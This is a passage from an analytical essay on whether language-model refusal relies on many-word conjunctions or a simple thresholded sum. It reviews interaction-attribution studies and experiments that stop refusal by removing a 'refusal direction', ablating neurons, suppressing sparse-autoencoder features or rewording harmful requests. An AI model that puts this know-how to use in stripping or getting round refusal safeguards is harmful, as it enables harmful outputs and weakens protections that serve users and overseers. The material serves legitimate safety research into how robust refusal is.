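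$$v = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + x_1 x_2 .$$

We can also write the same scores with $z_i = 1$ for a visible word and $z_i = 0$ for a hidden one:

$$v = -z_1 - z_2 + 4 z_1 z_2 .$$

This is an expansion in the AND basis, also called the Möbius basis. The last term is present only when both words are visible, and its coefficient of 4 is what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of the two words. In general, the coefficient for a set of words $S$ is

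$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T),$$

where $v(T)$ is the score when only the words in $T$ are visible. For the pair this gives $2 - (-1) - (-1) + 0 = 4$. The number of words in $S$ is the interaction order.

### One conjunction in two bases

Both expansions reproduce every score exactly, but a model can appear to combine many more words in one than in the other. A conjunction of $k$ words is a single term of order $k$ in the AND basis. With outputs 1 and 0, its Fourier coefficients have the same magnitude on all $2^k$ subsets of those words, so the share of weight at level $j$ is $\binom{k}{j}/2^k$. For a conjunction of ten words, level 5 has about a quarter of the weight and level 10 about a thousandth.

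The parity of $k$ inputs behaves the other way round. It is a single Fourier term, but in the AND basis it spreads over all the subsets, and the coefficient on the full set has size $2^k$. The conversion, with the signs used here, is

$$I(S) = 2^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} (-1)^{|T| - |S|}\, \hat v(T).$$

A Fourier coefficient of 0.001 on a set of ten words contributes about 1 to the AND coefficient on the same set, because of the factor $2^{|S|}$. So anyone who reports that a model uses "mostly low-order terms" has to say which basis they mean.

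### How few terms reproduce the output

A prompt of 100 words has about 79 million possible terms of order 5 or less, far too many to estimate one by one. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, finds the large Fourier terms with about 20,000 runs of the model. It chooses the masks so that many Fourier coefficients combine into a small number of sums. When only one coefficient in a sum is large, planned shifts of the masks change its sign in a pattern that identifies its words. The pattern comes from an error-correcting code, so the method can tolerate some interference from the smaller coefficients.

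Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In one, a small classifier judged whether film reviews were positive. In the other two, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from DROP, which requires operations such as counting or sorting facts in a paragraph, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. SPEX treated each word as a separate input for the reviews and DROP, and each sentence as a separate input for HotpotQA. The longest texts had about 1,000 words.

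They measured how well an expansion predicted scores under 10,000 new random masks, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score. SPEX improved by up to 20% on methods that give each word a separate value, so combinations matter. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, SPEX's most important third-order term consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

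Some combinations of words contributed to wrong answers. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. A fourth-order term combining both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards this answer. The model may have been responding to the wording of the familiar puzzle.

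In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about a tenth as many runs. They trained a set of decision trees to imitate the model's scores on masked inputs, then converted the trees into a Fourier expansion. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with captions, about 200 Fourier coefficients predicted the scores as well as the full expansion did.

They also found that when a high-order term has a large coefficient, the terms for its subsets usually do too. To measure this, they took the $k$ largest coefficients and calculated, for each one, what fraction of the sets formed by leaving out one member were also on the list. For example, if the list consists of the empty set, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, then $\{1,3\}$ scores one half because $\{1\}$ is on the list but $\{3\}$ isn't. The direct subset rate is the average score over the list. It was consistently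 above 80% in expansions that SPEX had fitted to samples from the reviews and the captioned images.

A high subset rate is evidence against isolated parities, which are the most noise-sensitive functions. But it isn't evidence against conjunctions, because a plain AND has equally large coefficients on all its subsets and would score 100%, as would a plain OR. So we can't tell from the subset rate whether a combination stops working when one word is missing or keeps working as long as one word remains.

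Butler and colleagues also used the expansions to choose which words to remove. For a function with only a few hundred terms, finding the $r$ words whose joint removal changes the score most is a manageable optimisation problem. Removing these words changed the models' outputs over 20% more than removing the words with the largest individual effects. Picking words one at a time may therefore overestimate the worst-case distance.

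### What a good low-order fit can miss

These results don't rule out large conjunctions. SPEX's decoder is only guaranteed to recover terms of order 5 or less, a limit Kang and colleagues chose because most of the important terms they saw were smaller than that. ProxySPEX's decision trees performed poorly when Butler and colleagues tested them on an artificial function made of ten isolated fifth-order terms.

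A more serious problem is that each random mask hides about half the words. All the words in a ten-word conjunction are then visible in only about one mask in 1,024, so the conjunction has very little effect on $R^2$. Suppose small combinations give a model's score a standard deviation of 1, and a conjunction of ten words adds 5 when all ten are visible. Across random masks, the conjunction contributes a variance of about $25/1024 \approx 0.024$, so an expansion that left it out could still reach an $R^2$ of 0.97 or more. But on the original prompt, where every word is visible, the expansion's prediction would be off by about five standard deviations.

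Refusal has to work on the original prompt and on prompts close to it, so a better test of the noise argument would hide about 5% of the words at a time. This would shift weight toward low levels, much as a conjunction of features that are each present 90% of the time has most of its weight there. The weight could then be mostly at low levels whether or not deleting a single word changes the outcome, so an experimenter would have to test single deletions directly.

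### Influence and weight in four models

Haris and colleagues measured how much individual tokens matter in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, using inputs of 256 tokens. They used geometric influence, the average absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to an input. In every model, between 5 and 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence.

The upper end of that range is less informative than it looks, because no more than ten tokens can each have at least a tenth of the total influence. That limit is already far below the 1,024 tokens with which Haris and colleagues contrast their count. Their limit comes from Friedgut's theorem, which says that a yes-or-no function with low total influence is close to one that depends on few inputs. The lower end is more informative, because five tokens with at least a tenth of the influence each have at least half of it between them,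 whereas an equal division would give each token 0.4%.

The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential, which partly agrees with earlier observations that models attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of what those tokens are. High influence may therefore reflect a token's position more than its meaning. Every token had some influence, so changing the less important ones can still have an effect. Influence also doesn't show how tokens combine, because five tokens can have all the influence whether the model adds their effects or responds only when all five are present.

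Haris and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on the weight at level 15 and above, this time including BERT. One bound comes from total influence. Each unit of weight at level 15 or above adds at least 15 to the total influence, so the weight at these levels is at most $I[v]/15$. The other comes from noise stability, using the lemma on high-level weight.

| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from total influence |
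|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |

Haris and colleagues label these figures as percentages. Even if the figures are really fractions, at most 2% of the weight in any of the four models is at level 15 or above. These functions are therefore very unlike a parity of many tokens.

The models could still contain long conjunctions. If a conjunction of 19 inputs outputs 1 or 0 and each input is present half the time, just under 1% of its weight is at level 15 or above, so it would satisfy the stability bounds for BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma. A conjunction of 16 such inputs has less than 0.03% of its weight at those levels and would also satisfy the bound for GPT-2. Conjunctions and much more robust rules both have low weight at high levels, so finding low weight there isn't evidence against premise 1.

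### Small changes to a prompt template

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give the most direct evidence that large combinations are unstable. They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared in five templates that differed only in formatting, such as "ANSWER:" instead of "Answer:" or "A)" instead of "A.". For each template, they masked every possible subset of the words in the question and its options, and recorded the model's log-odds for the correct answer.

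They then expanded the log-odds into AND terms and OR terms. An OR term is present when at least one of its words is visible. A score can be split between the two types in many ways, so they chose the split that minimized the sum of the terms' absolute values. In the examples they checked, the largest 3% to 5% of the terms closely reproduced the model's output for every mask.

In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" hardly affected the term for "lay" and "eggs" (0.62 to 0.61). But the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to $-0.06$, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

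To summarise such changes, Qin and colleagues compare each term's value $a$ under one template with its value $b$ under another:

$$\frac{|a - b|}{(|a| + |b|)/2} .$$

This is 0 if the term doesn't change and 2, the maximum, if it changes sign. Its average over all terms that are large under at least one of the two templates ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. These averages are very high, since a term that keeps its sign would have to grow to about four and a half times its size to score 1.27, and two unrelated random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero score 1.44 on average.

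Yet the answers were more stable than the terms. When the template changed the model's answer, about half of the large terms changed sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and approximate size. Most large terms were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. A model's output is the sum of many terms, and large changes in them can cancel, so unstable terms are not enough to show that a decision is fragile.

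Qin and colleagues next divided the terms into three groups, according to whether they involved up to a third of the words, up to two thirds, or more. The low-order terms changed least and the high-order terms changed most. Four factors made models steadier overall:

- Models tuned to follow instructions were almost always steadier than the base models they came from. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 1.47 after tuning and 1.66 before.
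- Larger models were steadier than smaller ones of the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were steadier than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of them.
- Including solved examples in the prompt helped, and the first example usually helped most.

All four factors mainly stabilized the low-order terms and left the high-order terms almost as unstable as before. Qin and colleagues found the same patterns when they paraphrased or reordered open-ended instructions, so the result isn't limited to changes in punctuation and capitalization.

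If refusal depended on a high-order combination of words, these findings would suggest that it is both fragile and hard to stabilise by the usual training. They would then be good evidence for the noise argument, provided the instability comes from the model and not from how the terms are calculated.

### Whether the calculation creates the instability

An AND term of order $k$ is an alternating sum of $2^k$ scores. Suppose a new template shifts each score by a small, independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Variances add, so the term shifts with standard deviation $2^{k/2}\sigma$. This is $2\sigma$ for a pair of words and $32\sigma$ for a set of ten, even though the model's scores are equally stable on every masked prompt.

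The table shows what would happen to terms that have a value of 1 under the first template, first with $\sigma = 0.1$ and then with half as much jitter:

| Order | Typical shift at $\sigma = 0.1$ | Share of terms that change sign | Score at $\sigma = 0.1$ | Score at $\sigma = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | almost none | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 4% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 38% | 1.33 | 1.05 |

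Equal jitter thus reproduces both the finding that high-order terms are the least stable and the finding about the four factors. Halving the jitter everywhere cuts the score of a second-order term by half but that of a tenth-order term by only about a fifth, because large shifts bring the score close to its maximum of 2. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the improvement had mostly been limited to low-order combinations.

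Qin and colleagues don't control for this. They show that their ranking of models hardly depends on how large a term must be to count, and that their conclusions hold for other datasets and kinds of rewording, but these checks wouldn't remove a distortion that grows with the order. Kang and colleagues warn about the same problem in general terms. They chose the Fourier basis partly because the AND basis can amplify small variations in the scores, and they report that an earlier algorithm that used the AND basis failed in practice for this reason.

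But real shifts aren't fully independent, which makes the distortion smaller. If a new template raises every score by the same amount, the alternating sums cancel it and no AND term changes. If it changes only the separate effects of individual words, only first-order terms change. The part of the shift that depends on many words at once does affect high-order terms, and nobody has measured how much of it resembles random jitter.

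There are two fairly simple ways to find out. An experimenter could take the scores from one template, add artificial jitter as large as the shifts between templates, and recalculate the terms. If instability grew with order in the same way as in the real data, the instability in the real data would not be evidence about how the model combines words. The experimenter could also repeat the comparison in the Fourier basis. Each Fourier coefficient is a signed average over all $2^n$ masks, so independent jitter affects coefficients of every order equally.

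### The earlier result on image classifiers

Ren and colleagues made a similar claim about attacks on image classifiers, but with a different definition of order. They take two parts of an image, $i$ and $j$, and a set $S$ of $m$ other parts that stay visible. The interaction between $i$ and $j$ is the average, over all such sets, of

$$v(S_{ij}) - v(S_i) - v(S_j) + v(S),$$

where the subscripts show which of the two parts are visible along with $S$. Here the order is $m$, the size of the visible context. Every interaction combines only four scores before averaging, so independent jitter doesn't grow with the order, and the objection to Qin and colleagues' result doesn't apply.

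In ResNet-18, a standard network, an attack hardly changed interactions in which less than half the image was visible. When 95% of the image was visible, the average interaction fell from 0.01 to $-0.059$. In networks trained to resist attacks, high-order interactions were less vulnerable, and low- and middle-order interactions accounted for more of the attack's effect.

Ren and colleagues support this with a theorem. If $v(S)$ is the uncertainty about the image's class given the visible parts, then the interaction equals the information shared by $i$, $j$ and the class once the context is known. They argue informally that high-order interactions are affected more because a larger context contains more pixels that the attacker has changed, but the theorem does not prove this. The experiments also used the log-probability of the correct class instead of this uncertainty.

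This explanation makes the result less relevant to conjunctions. The attacker optimises the change for the whole image, so masking most of the image also hides most of the attack. We would therefore expect larger effects at high orders even if the network used only simple combinations. In terms of AND coefficients, the expression for a given $S$ is the sum of $I(T \cup \{i,j\})$ over all subsets $T$ of $S$. A change in the second-order term $I(\{i,j\})$ therefore appears at every context size, and a large context adds many more terms of all orders.

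The attacks were sensitive to random changes. When Ren and colleagues replaced a random 10% of the pixels in successful attacks on ResNet-18 with the average of their surroundings, the network classified 20% of the images correctly again. With 30% of the pixels replaced, it classified 44% correctly. The researchers take this as evidence that the attacks depend on high-order interactions. The result also fits the simpler explanation that the attacker's carefully chosen changes stop working when some of them are missing.

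### From masked words to refusal

Masking a word can remove the harmful meaning that a jailbreak has to preserve, so masking is not a jailbreak. Masked prompts are also unlike normal text, so the placeholders themselves may affect a model's output. Qin and colleagues changed the template instead, which is closer to harmless noise, but they measured answers to multiple-choice questions and ordinary instructions.

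Words may also be the wrong inputs for describing refusal. Suppose refusal requires three concepts, and the prompt expresses each with two words, either of which is enough. The conjunction has order 3 in terms of concepts, but its AND terms reach order 6 in terms of words. A high interaction order among words can therefore come from redundancy in the prompt, and this redundancy makes refusal more robust.

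The same mathematics applies to parts of the model, which an experimenter can switch off individually or together. Butler and colleagues applied it to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in three groups of three layers in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They used the model's accuracy on history questions as the score. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a much larger share of the weight in the last layers than in the first. To test premise 1 this way, an experimenter would switch off the internal features thought to produce refusal and use the log-odds of refusal as the score.

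## Whether refusal depends on few features or many

Researchers who study refusal itself usually change a model's internal activity instead of masking words in its prompt, and their findings seem to conflict. Removing a single direction from this activity can stop a model from refusing, yet refusal often survives the loss of many individual components. Both findings concern how a model turns its recognition of harm into a refusal. The evidence suggests that the model does this by adding up signals and refusing if the total passes a threshold, rather than by requiring a long list of conditions to hold at once. Much less is known about how many features a model combines to recognise harm.

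### Recognition and readout

We can split the refusal function into two steps, $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The function $h$ turns the features of a prompt into internal signals of harm, and the readout $g$ turns those signals into a decision to refuse or answer.

Suppose a model switches on an internal harm signal only when ten features of the prompt are all present, and the readout produces a refusal whenever that signal is on. Refusal then has degree 1 as a function of the signal, but is a conjunction of order 10 as a function of the prompt's features. An experimenter who switches off the signal will conclude that refusal depends on one thing, but a user who can only change the prompt can stop the refusal by hiding any one of the ten features. A simple readout is therefore compatible with premise 1, but it means that any conjunction must be in $h$.

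### The refusal direction

At each point in its computation, a language model holds a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a position $z$ in a space with that many dimensions. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues computed the average position on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and took the direction from one average to the other as the refusal direction. When they removed this direction from a model's activity, the model answered harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing the direction tends to have little effect on benchmark scores, except on a test of truthfulness.

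The simplest readout with these properties refuses when the position lies far enough along the direction $r$:

$$r \cdot z = \sum_j r_j z_j > \theta .$$

This is a threshold function. Any number of features can contribute to the sum on the left, so the existence of a refusal direction doesn't show that refusal depends on a single feature.

The same formula explains how removing one direction can stop refusal even if the model has many copies of the signal. Suppose eight components each add 1 along the refusal direction when a prompt is harmful, and the model refuses when the total is at least 3. Switching off any five components leaves a total of 3, so the model still refuses. But removing the direction sets the total to 0 however many components contribute, so the model no longer refuses.

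In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has its own version of the refusal direction. Removing all of them stops nearly all refusals, and leaving the layer with the most effective version untouched makes no difference. This is weak evidence for redundancy across layers, because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers receive. Whatever the untouched layer contributes is still there one layer later, where the intervention removes it.

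Switching off one component at a time is a better test. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* did this for all 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and switching off any one head stopped no refusals. Switching off all the heads in a middle layer didn't stop any either. If refusal in this model required signals from several heads together, switching off one of those heads would have been enough to stop it.

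### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to search for more directions. A direction had to meet two requirements. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone built on perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ contains every combination

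$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N$$

in which no $\lambda_i$ is negative and at least one is positive.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers may convert activity along one into activity along another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where intervening on one doesn't change activity along the others. They found several and concluded that distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

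The directions in a cone are not backups for one another, because the search selected directions whose individual removal is enough to stop a refusal. A strict conjunction, in which refusal requires every direction, doesn't fit well either, because adding just one direction can make the model refuse a harmless prompt.

If refusal depends on a sum of features that only just exceeds a threshold, removing one direction could stop refusal and adding one could cause it. Suppose two directions each contribute 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses when the total is above 1.5. Removing either direction on a harmful prompt leaves a total of 1, so the model doesn't refuse. Adding 2 units of either direction on a harmless prompt raises the total to 2, so it does. If refusal instead required both directions to be active, the same results could occur only if adding one direction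 also activated the other in later layers.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also argues that the decision involves several directions, at least in Qwen models. Its author manipulated the start of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses just enough that the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. Because all 70 were harmful, a difference between the two groups should reflect the decision rather than the presence of harm. The best direction obtained by subtracting averages ranked a refused request above an answered one 73% of the time, compared with 85% for a linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. The probe was also better in the three other Qwen sizes tested, but not in SmolLM2.

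A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the internal activity, so it also uses a single direction. Its better score therefore doesn't show that several directions are needed, only that subtracting averages didn't find the best direction for separating the two groups.

### Whether the contributions add up

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) tested more directly whether contributions to refusal add up. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. They averaged the scores of tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and subtracted the average for tokens that typically begin an answer, such as "Sure". The sign of this difference, called the refusal gap, correctly predicted the model's behaviour on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts in three model families.

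To find the neurons that influence the gap, they scrambled letters in the alarming words of 16 harmful prompts and recorded how each neuron's activity changed. They multiplied this change by the neuron's effect on the gap and ranked the neurons by the result. In Qwen3-4B, the top 50 of about 350,000 neurons were all in the last fifth of the layers.

On 200 other harmful prompts, switching off these 50 neurons reduced the gap by 57%, whereas switching off 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2%. Switching off the top 10 reduced it by only 2%, the top 20 by 40%, and the top 200 by 71%. If refusal had required all of these neurons to be active together, switching off just one would have had the full effect.

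Liu and colleagues also switched off neurons in pairs. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the gap without neuron $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change without both $i$ and $j$. They measured the departure from simple addition as

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \frac{|\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j|}{|\Delta_{ij}|} .$$

If the two contributions add up, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is 0. If the gap depends on an AND of the two neurons, losing either has the same effect $\Delta$ as losing both, so $\varepsilon_{ij} = |\Delta - 2\Delta|/|\Delta| = 1$. An OR also gives 1, because losing either neuron alone has no effect. The average in Qwen3-4B was 0.022, very close to pure addition.

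That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average covers only pairs in which each neuron had a measurable effect on its own. It therefore leaves out neurons that are pure backups for each other. Near-additivity is also almost guaranteed within a layer, because the neurons there receive the same input and switching one off doesn't affect the others. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off groups of neurons had an effect 11% to 37% larger than the sum of their predicted contributions, which could mean that some neurons partly compensate for others.

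The 50 neurons may also control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. When Liu and colleagues switched them off in Qwen3-4B, the form of the response changed for 80% of 520 harmful requests. In 57% of cases, a stock refusal turned into a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three responses complied, all with disclaimers. The warnings persisted even with 500 neurons switched off.

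However, Liu and colleagues report that the same intervention turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance on the original 16 prompts. The two results are hard to reconcile. The smaller test generated only 60 tokens per response and may have counted as compliance some responses that the larger test would have classed as warnings. If a warning without an answer still counts as a refusal, the larger test shows that refusal has a substantial backup.

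Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety* presents the method to security teams as a way to measure how much of a model's safety depends on "a thin, easily removed layer". In Qwen3-4B, that layer seems to consist mostly of the stock phrases.

The results vary by model. Switching off the corresponding 50 neurons reduced the gap by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) studied Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that switching off a larger share of neurons, 0.1%, reduced refusals by more than half. Base models already have a similar structure before any refusal training. That would make sense if models first learn to distinguish harmful from harmless text, and refusal training then connects this distinction to a response.

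### Features that switch on when others are removed

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large set. The dormant backups that Prakash and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were sparse autoencoder features.

Prakash and colleagues discovered the backup features by accident. Their search had produced 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma that seemed necessary for refusal, but 77 of those in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts where they were supposed to matter. When the researchers left the inactive features out of the intervention, the number of harmful prompts it worked on, out of 861, fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though removing an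 inactive feature should have no effect. The inactive features probably switch on once the active ones are removed.

Such backups make experiments harder to interpret. An experimenter who removes one feature and sees no change might conclude that the feature does nothing, when another feature has taken its place.

Prakash and colleagues also looked for interactions by training two models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. One was a linear probe, and the other added a term for every pair of features:

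$$\hat y = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j\rangle\, x_i x_j ,$$

where each feature $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a short list of numbers $v_i$ that determines how it combines with others. In Llama, removing features chosen with the pairwise model stopped refusal on 57% of prompts, or about 490. Removing features chosen with the linear probe worked on 101. Prakash and colleagues conclude that refusal features interact in a fundamentally non-linear way.

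The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactions between features, because the selection rules also differed. The linear probe's features were selected for having the largest weights, while the pairwise model's were selected for being most similar to features already known to be important, which is an advantage in itself. Even if the pairwise model won a fair comparison, that would be evidence only for combinations of two features, and the noise argument depends on combinations of many more.

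### Separate features for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* offers a way to distinguish the two. For each of seven categories of harmful request, it identifies the features most important for refusal. It classes the features important in every category as refusal features (seven in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B) and those specific to some categories as harm features.

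Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random feature sets a hundred times larger reduced it by 5% and 19%. The harm features therefore contribute to the activity of the refusal features. The labels are less certain, because this definition would count a feature that detects every kind of harm as a refusal feature.

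If several detectors for different kinds of harm feed one shared set of refusal features, the overall rule might be an OR across categories, meaning that any one kind of harm is enough to trigger refusal. Perturbation probing gives some support for separate detectors. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search with prompts about suicide, a third of the top 50 neurons were different, and the most important neuron from the general search wasn't in the top 500. Switching off the general neurons made the model refuse more clearly on 7 of 17 suicide prompts.

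The sparse-autoencoder study also compared fluent rewordings of harmful requests with blunt versions of the same requests:

| Model | Rewording | Drop in refusal features | Drop in harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Answered | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refused | 18% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answered | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refused | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successful rewordings greatly weakened the refusal features but hardly affected the harm features. If the features are labelled correctly, the model still detected most of the harm but didn't refuse. Harm detection that requires several conditions at once wouldn't explain these failures, because a rewording that broke one condition would have removed the harm signal.

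### Harmful content and alarming words

Studying recognition requires varying the content of prompts. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* does this by crossing harmful content with alarming wording. The harmless prompts with alarming wording come from a collection of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The harmful prompts with and without alarming words come from a single collection, but they are different requests rather than edited versions of the same ones.

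| Model | Harmful, alarming | Harmful, plain | Harmless, alarming | Harmless, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 59% | 8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 12% | not reported |

With only two inputs, we can write out the whole Fourier expansion. Let $h = +1$ for harmful content and $-1$ for harmless, and $a = +1$ for alarming wording and $-1$ for plain. The refusal rate is

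$$p(h, a) = c_0 + c_h\, h + c_a\, a + c_{ha}\, h a .$$

As before, each coefficient is the average of the output multiplied by the matching product of inputs. If $q$ is the missing rate for SmolLM2, its coefficients are

$$c_0 = \frac{1.37 + q}{4}, \quad c_h = \frac{1.13 - q}{4}, \quad c_a = \frac{0.19 - q}{4}, \quad c_{ha} = \frac{q - 0.05}{4} .$$

The paper also reports a logistic regression on these data, and its coefficients suggest that $q$ is somewhere between 1% and 7%. At 5%, the interaction is exactly zero. For any value from 0% to 10%, it is within 0.0125 of zero. We can compare both models with three simple rules:

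| Rule or model | $c_0$ | Harm, $c_h$ | Alarming wording, $c_a$ | Interaction, $c_{ha}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if harmful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse if harmful and alarming | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Refuse if harmful or alarming | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| SmolLM2, assuming $q = 5\%$ | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

SmolLM2's refusal behavior looks like a weak version of the rule "refuse if harmful". For any $q$ up to 10%, harmful content accounts for at least 97% of the sum of the squared non-constant coefficients. The effect of wording on harmful prompts is small (66% versus 59%) and uncertain. With 120 prompts per cell, the number used for Qwen, the standard error of this seven-point difference would be about six points.

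Qwen's behavior falls between "refuse if harmful" and "refuse if harmful or alarming". If Qwen refused only prompts that were both, the interaction between harmful content and alarming wording would be positive, but it is negative. A threshold on the sum of the two features could produce the same numbers as an OR, though. If harmful content alone takes a prompt past the threshold, alarming wording can change the outcome only on harmless prompts. Where the refusal rate is already 100%, it also can't show whether alarming wording makes refusal stronger.

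Qwen's coefficients for wording and interaction are probably too large in magnitude. Its two groups of harmless prompts came from different collections, so some of the 51-point difference between them may reflect style or topic rather than alarming words.

The study also used a probe trained on Qwen's internal activity to score each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 1. Both groups of harmful prompts averaged 0.98, so the probe didn't depend on alarming words. The harmless but alarming prompts averaged 0.23, yet Qwen refused 59% of them. Either Qwen refuses at quite low levels of perceived harm, or alarming words can trigger refusal other than through the signal the probe measures.

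### Which rule fits each step

A threshold on a sum best describes the readout. It explains why the effect grows gradually as more neurons are switched off, why pairs of neurons have nearly additive effects, and why one direction can control an outcome to which many components contribute. In some models, backups make the readout more robust than a plain sum would be. A long conjunction fits the evidence poorly, and a single feature fits only if we count the total as the feature. All this evidence comes from open models, most with fewer than ten billion parameters, so frontier models may work differently.

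The most plausible rule so far for recognition is an OR across kinds of harm, meaning that a request counts as harmful if it fits any one kind. The evidence for this is thin, and nobody has shown how many concepts must be present together within one kind. Premise 1 is about that number, and the two-by-two experiment can't measure it because it treats "harmful" as a single yes-or-no input.

A smaller test in the same paper suggests that context matters as well as topic. It used 24 requests that could serve a good or bad purpose, such as getting into a locked phone. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 71% when the prompt gave a harmful purpose, 62% when it gave none, and 33% when it gave a harmless one. The stated purpose changed the outcome for some requests, but the model could be subtracting it from a total or treating it as one of several conditions that must all hold.

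A larger version of the two-by-two design could distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter could vary the action, target and purpose of each request independently, giving eight versions, and expand the refusal rate in the same way. If refusal required all three parts to be harmful, the coefficient for each pair of parts would be $+\tfrac18$. If any one harmful part were enough, it would be $-\tfrac18$, and if any two were enough, it would be 0. Recording the harm signal alongside the refusal rate would show whether the parts are combined during recognition or only in the readout.

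## Whether safety training learns a rule that is too simple

According to the noise argument, refusal is fragile because it is a complicated rule. A rival explanation is that the rule is too simple. Whether a request is harmful depends on several things at once, but safety training may teach the model a shortcut that gives the right output on almost every training prompt. Jailbreaks would then be prompts on which the shortcut is wrong. Research on transformers gives this some support, since they tend to learn functions that are less sensitive to changes in the input than the ones behind their training data. But if simplicity means low sensitivity, a long conjunction can be simpler than a rule with a single feature.

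### A shortcut that fits the training data

In the mystery novel example, suppose a model should refuse if a prompt asks for the culprit and concerns this particular novel. Its developers train it on 1,000 prompts:

| Type of prompt | Number | Correct output | Output of the rule "refuse if the word 'murderer' appears" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for this novel's culprit, using "murderer" | 490 | Refuse | Refuse |
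| Asks for this novel's culprit in other words | 10 | Refuse | Answer |
| Asks about the murderer in another novel | 10 | Answer | Refuse |
| Harmless, without the word | 490 | Answer | Answer |

The one-word rule is right on 98% of these prompts, and the true conjunction does better on only 20 of them. After training, the model always applies the one-word rule when a user asks "Which guest should the inspector have arrested?"

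Both explanations predict that rewording can break a refusal, but the shortcut also refuses harmless questions about other novels, while a correct conjunction doesn't. If random noise deletes each feature with 5% probability, it breaks 5% of the shortcut's refusals and 40% of the refusals from a conjunction of ten features.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Qwen2.5-1.5B often refused harmless prompts that only sounded alarming, as we would expect if it had learned a shortcut. But it didn't need trigger words to refuse harmful prompts, so any shortcut would have to use an internal concept, such as "this sounds violent", rather than a list of words.

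### Why transformers favour insensitive functions

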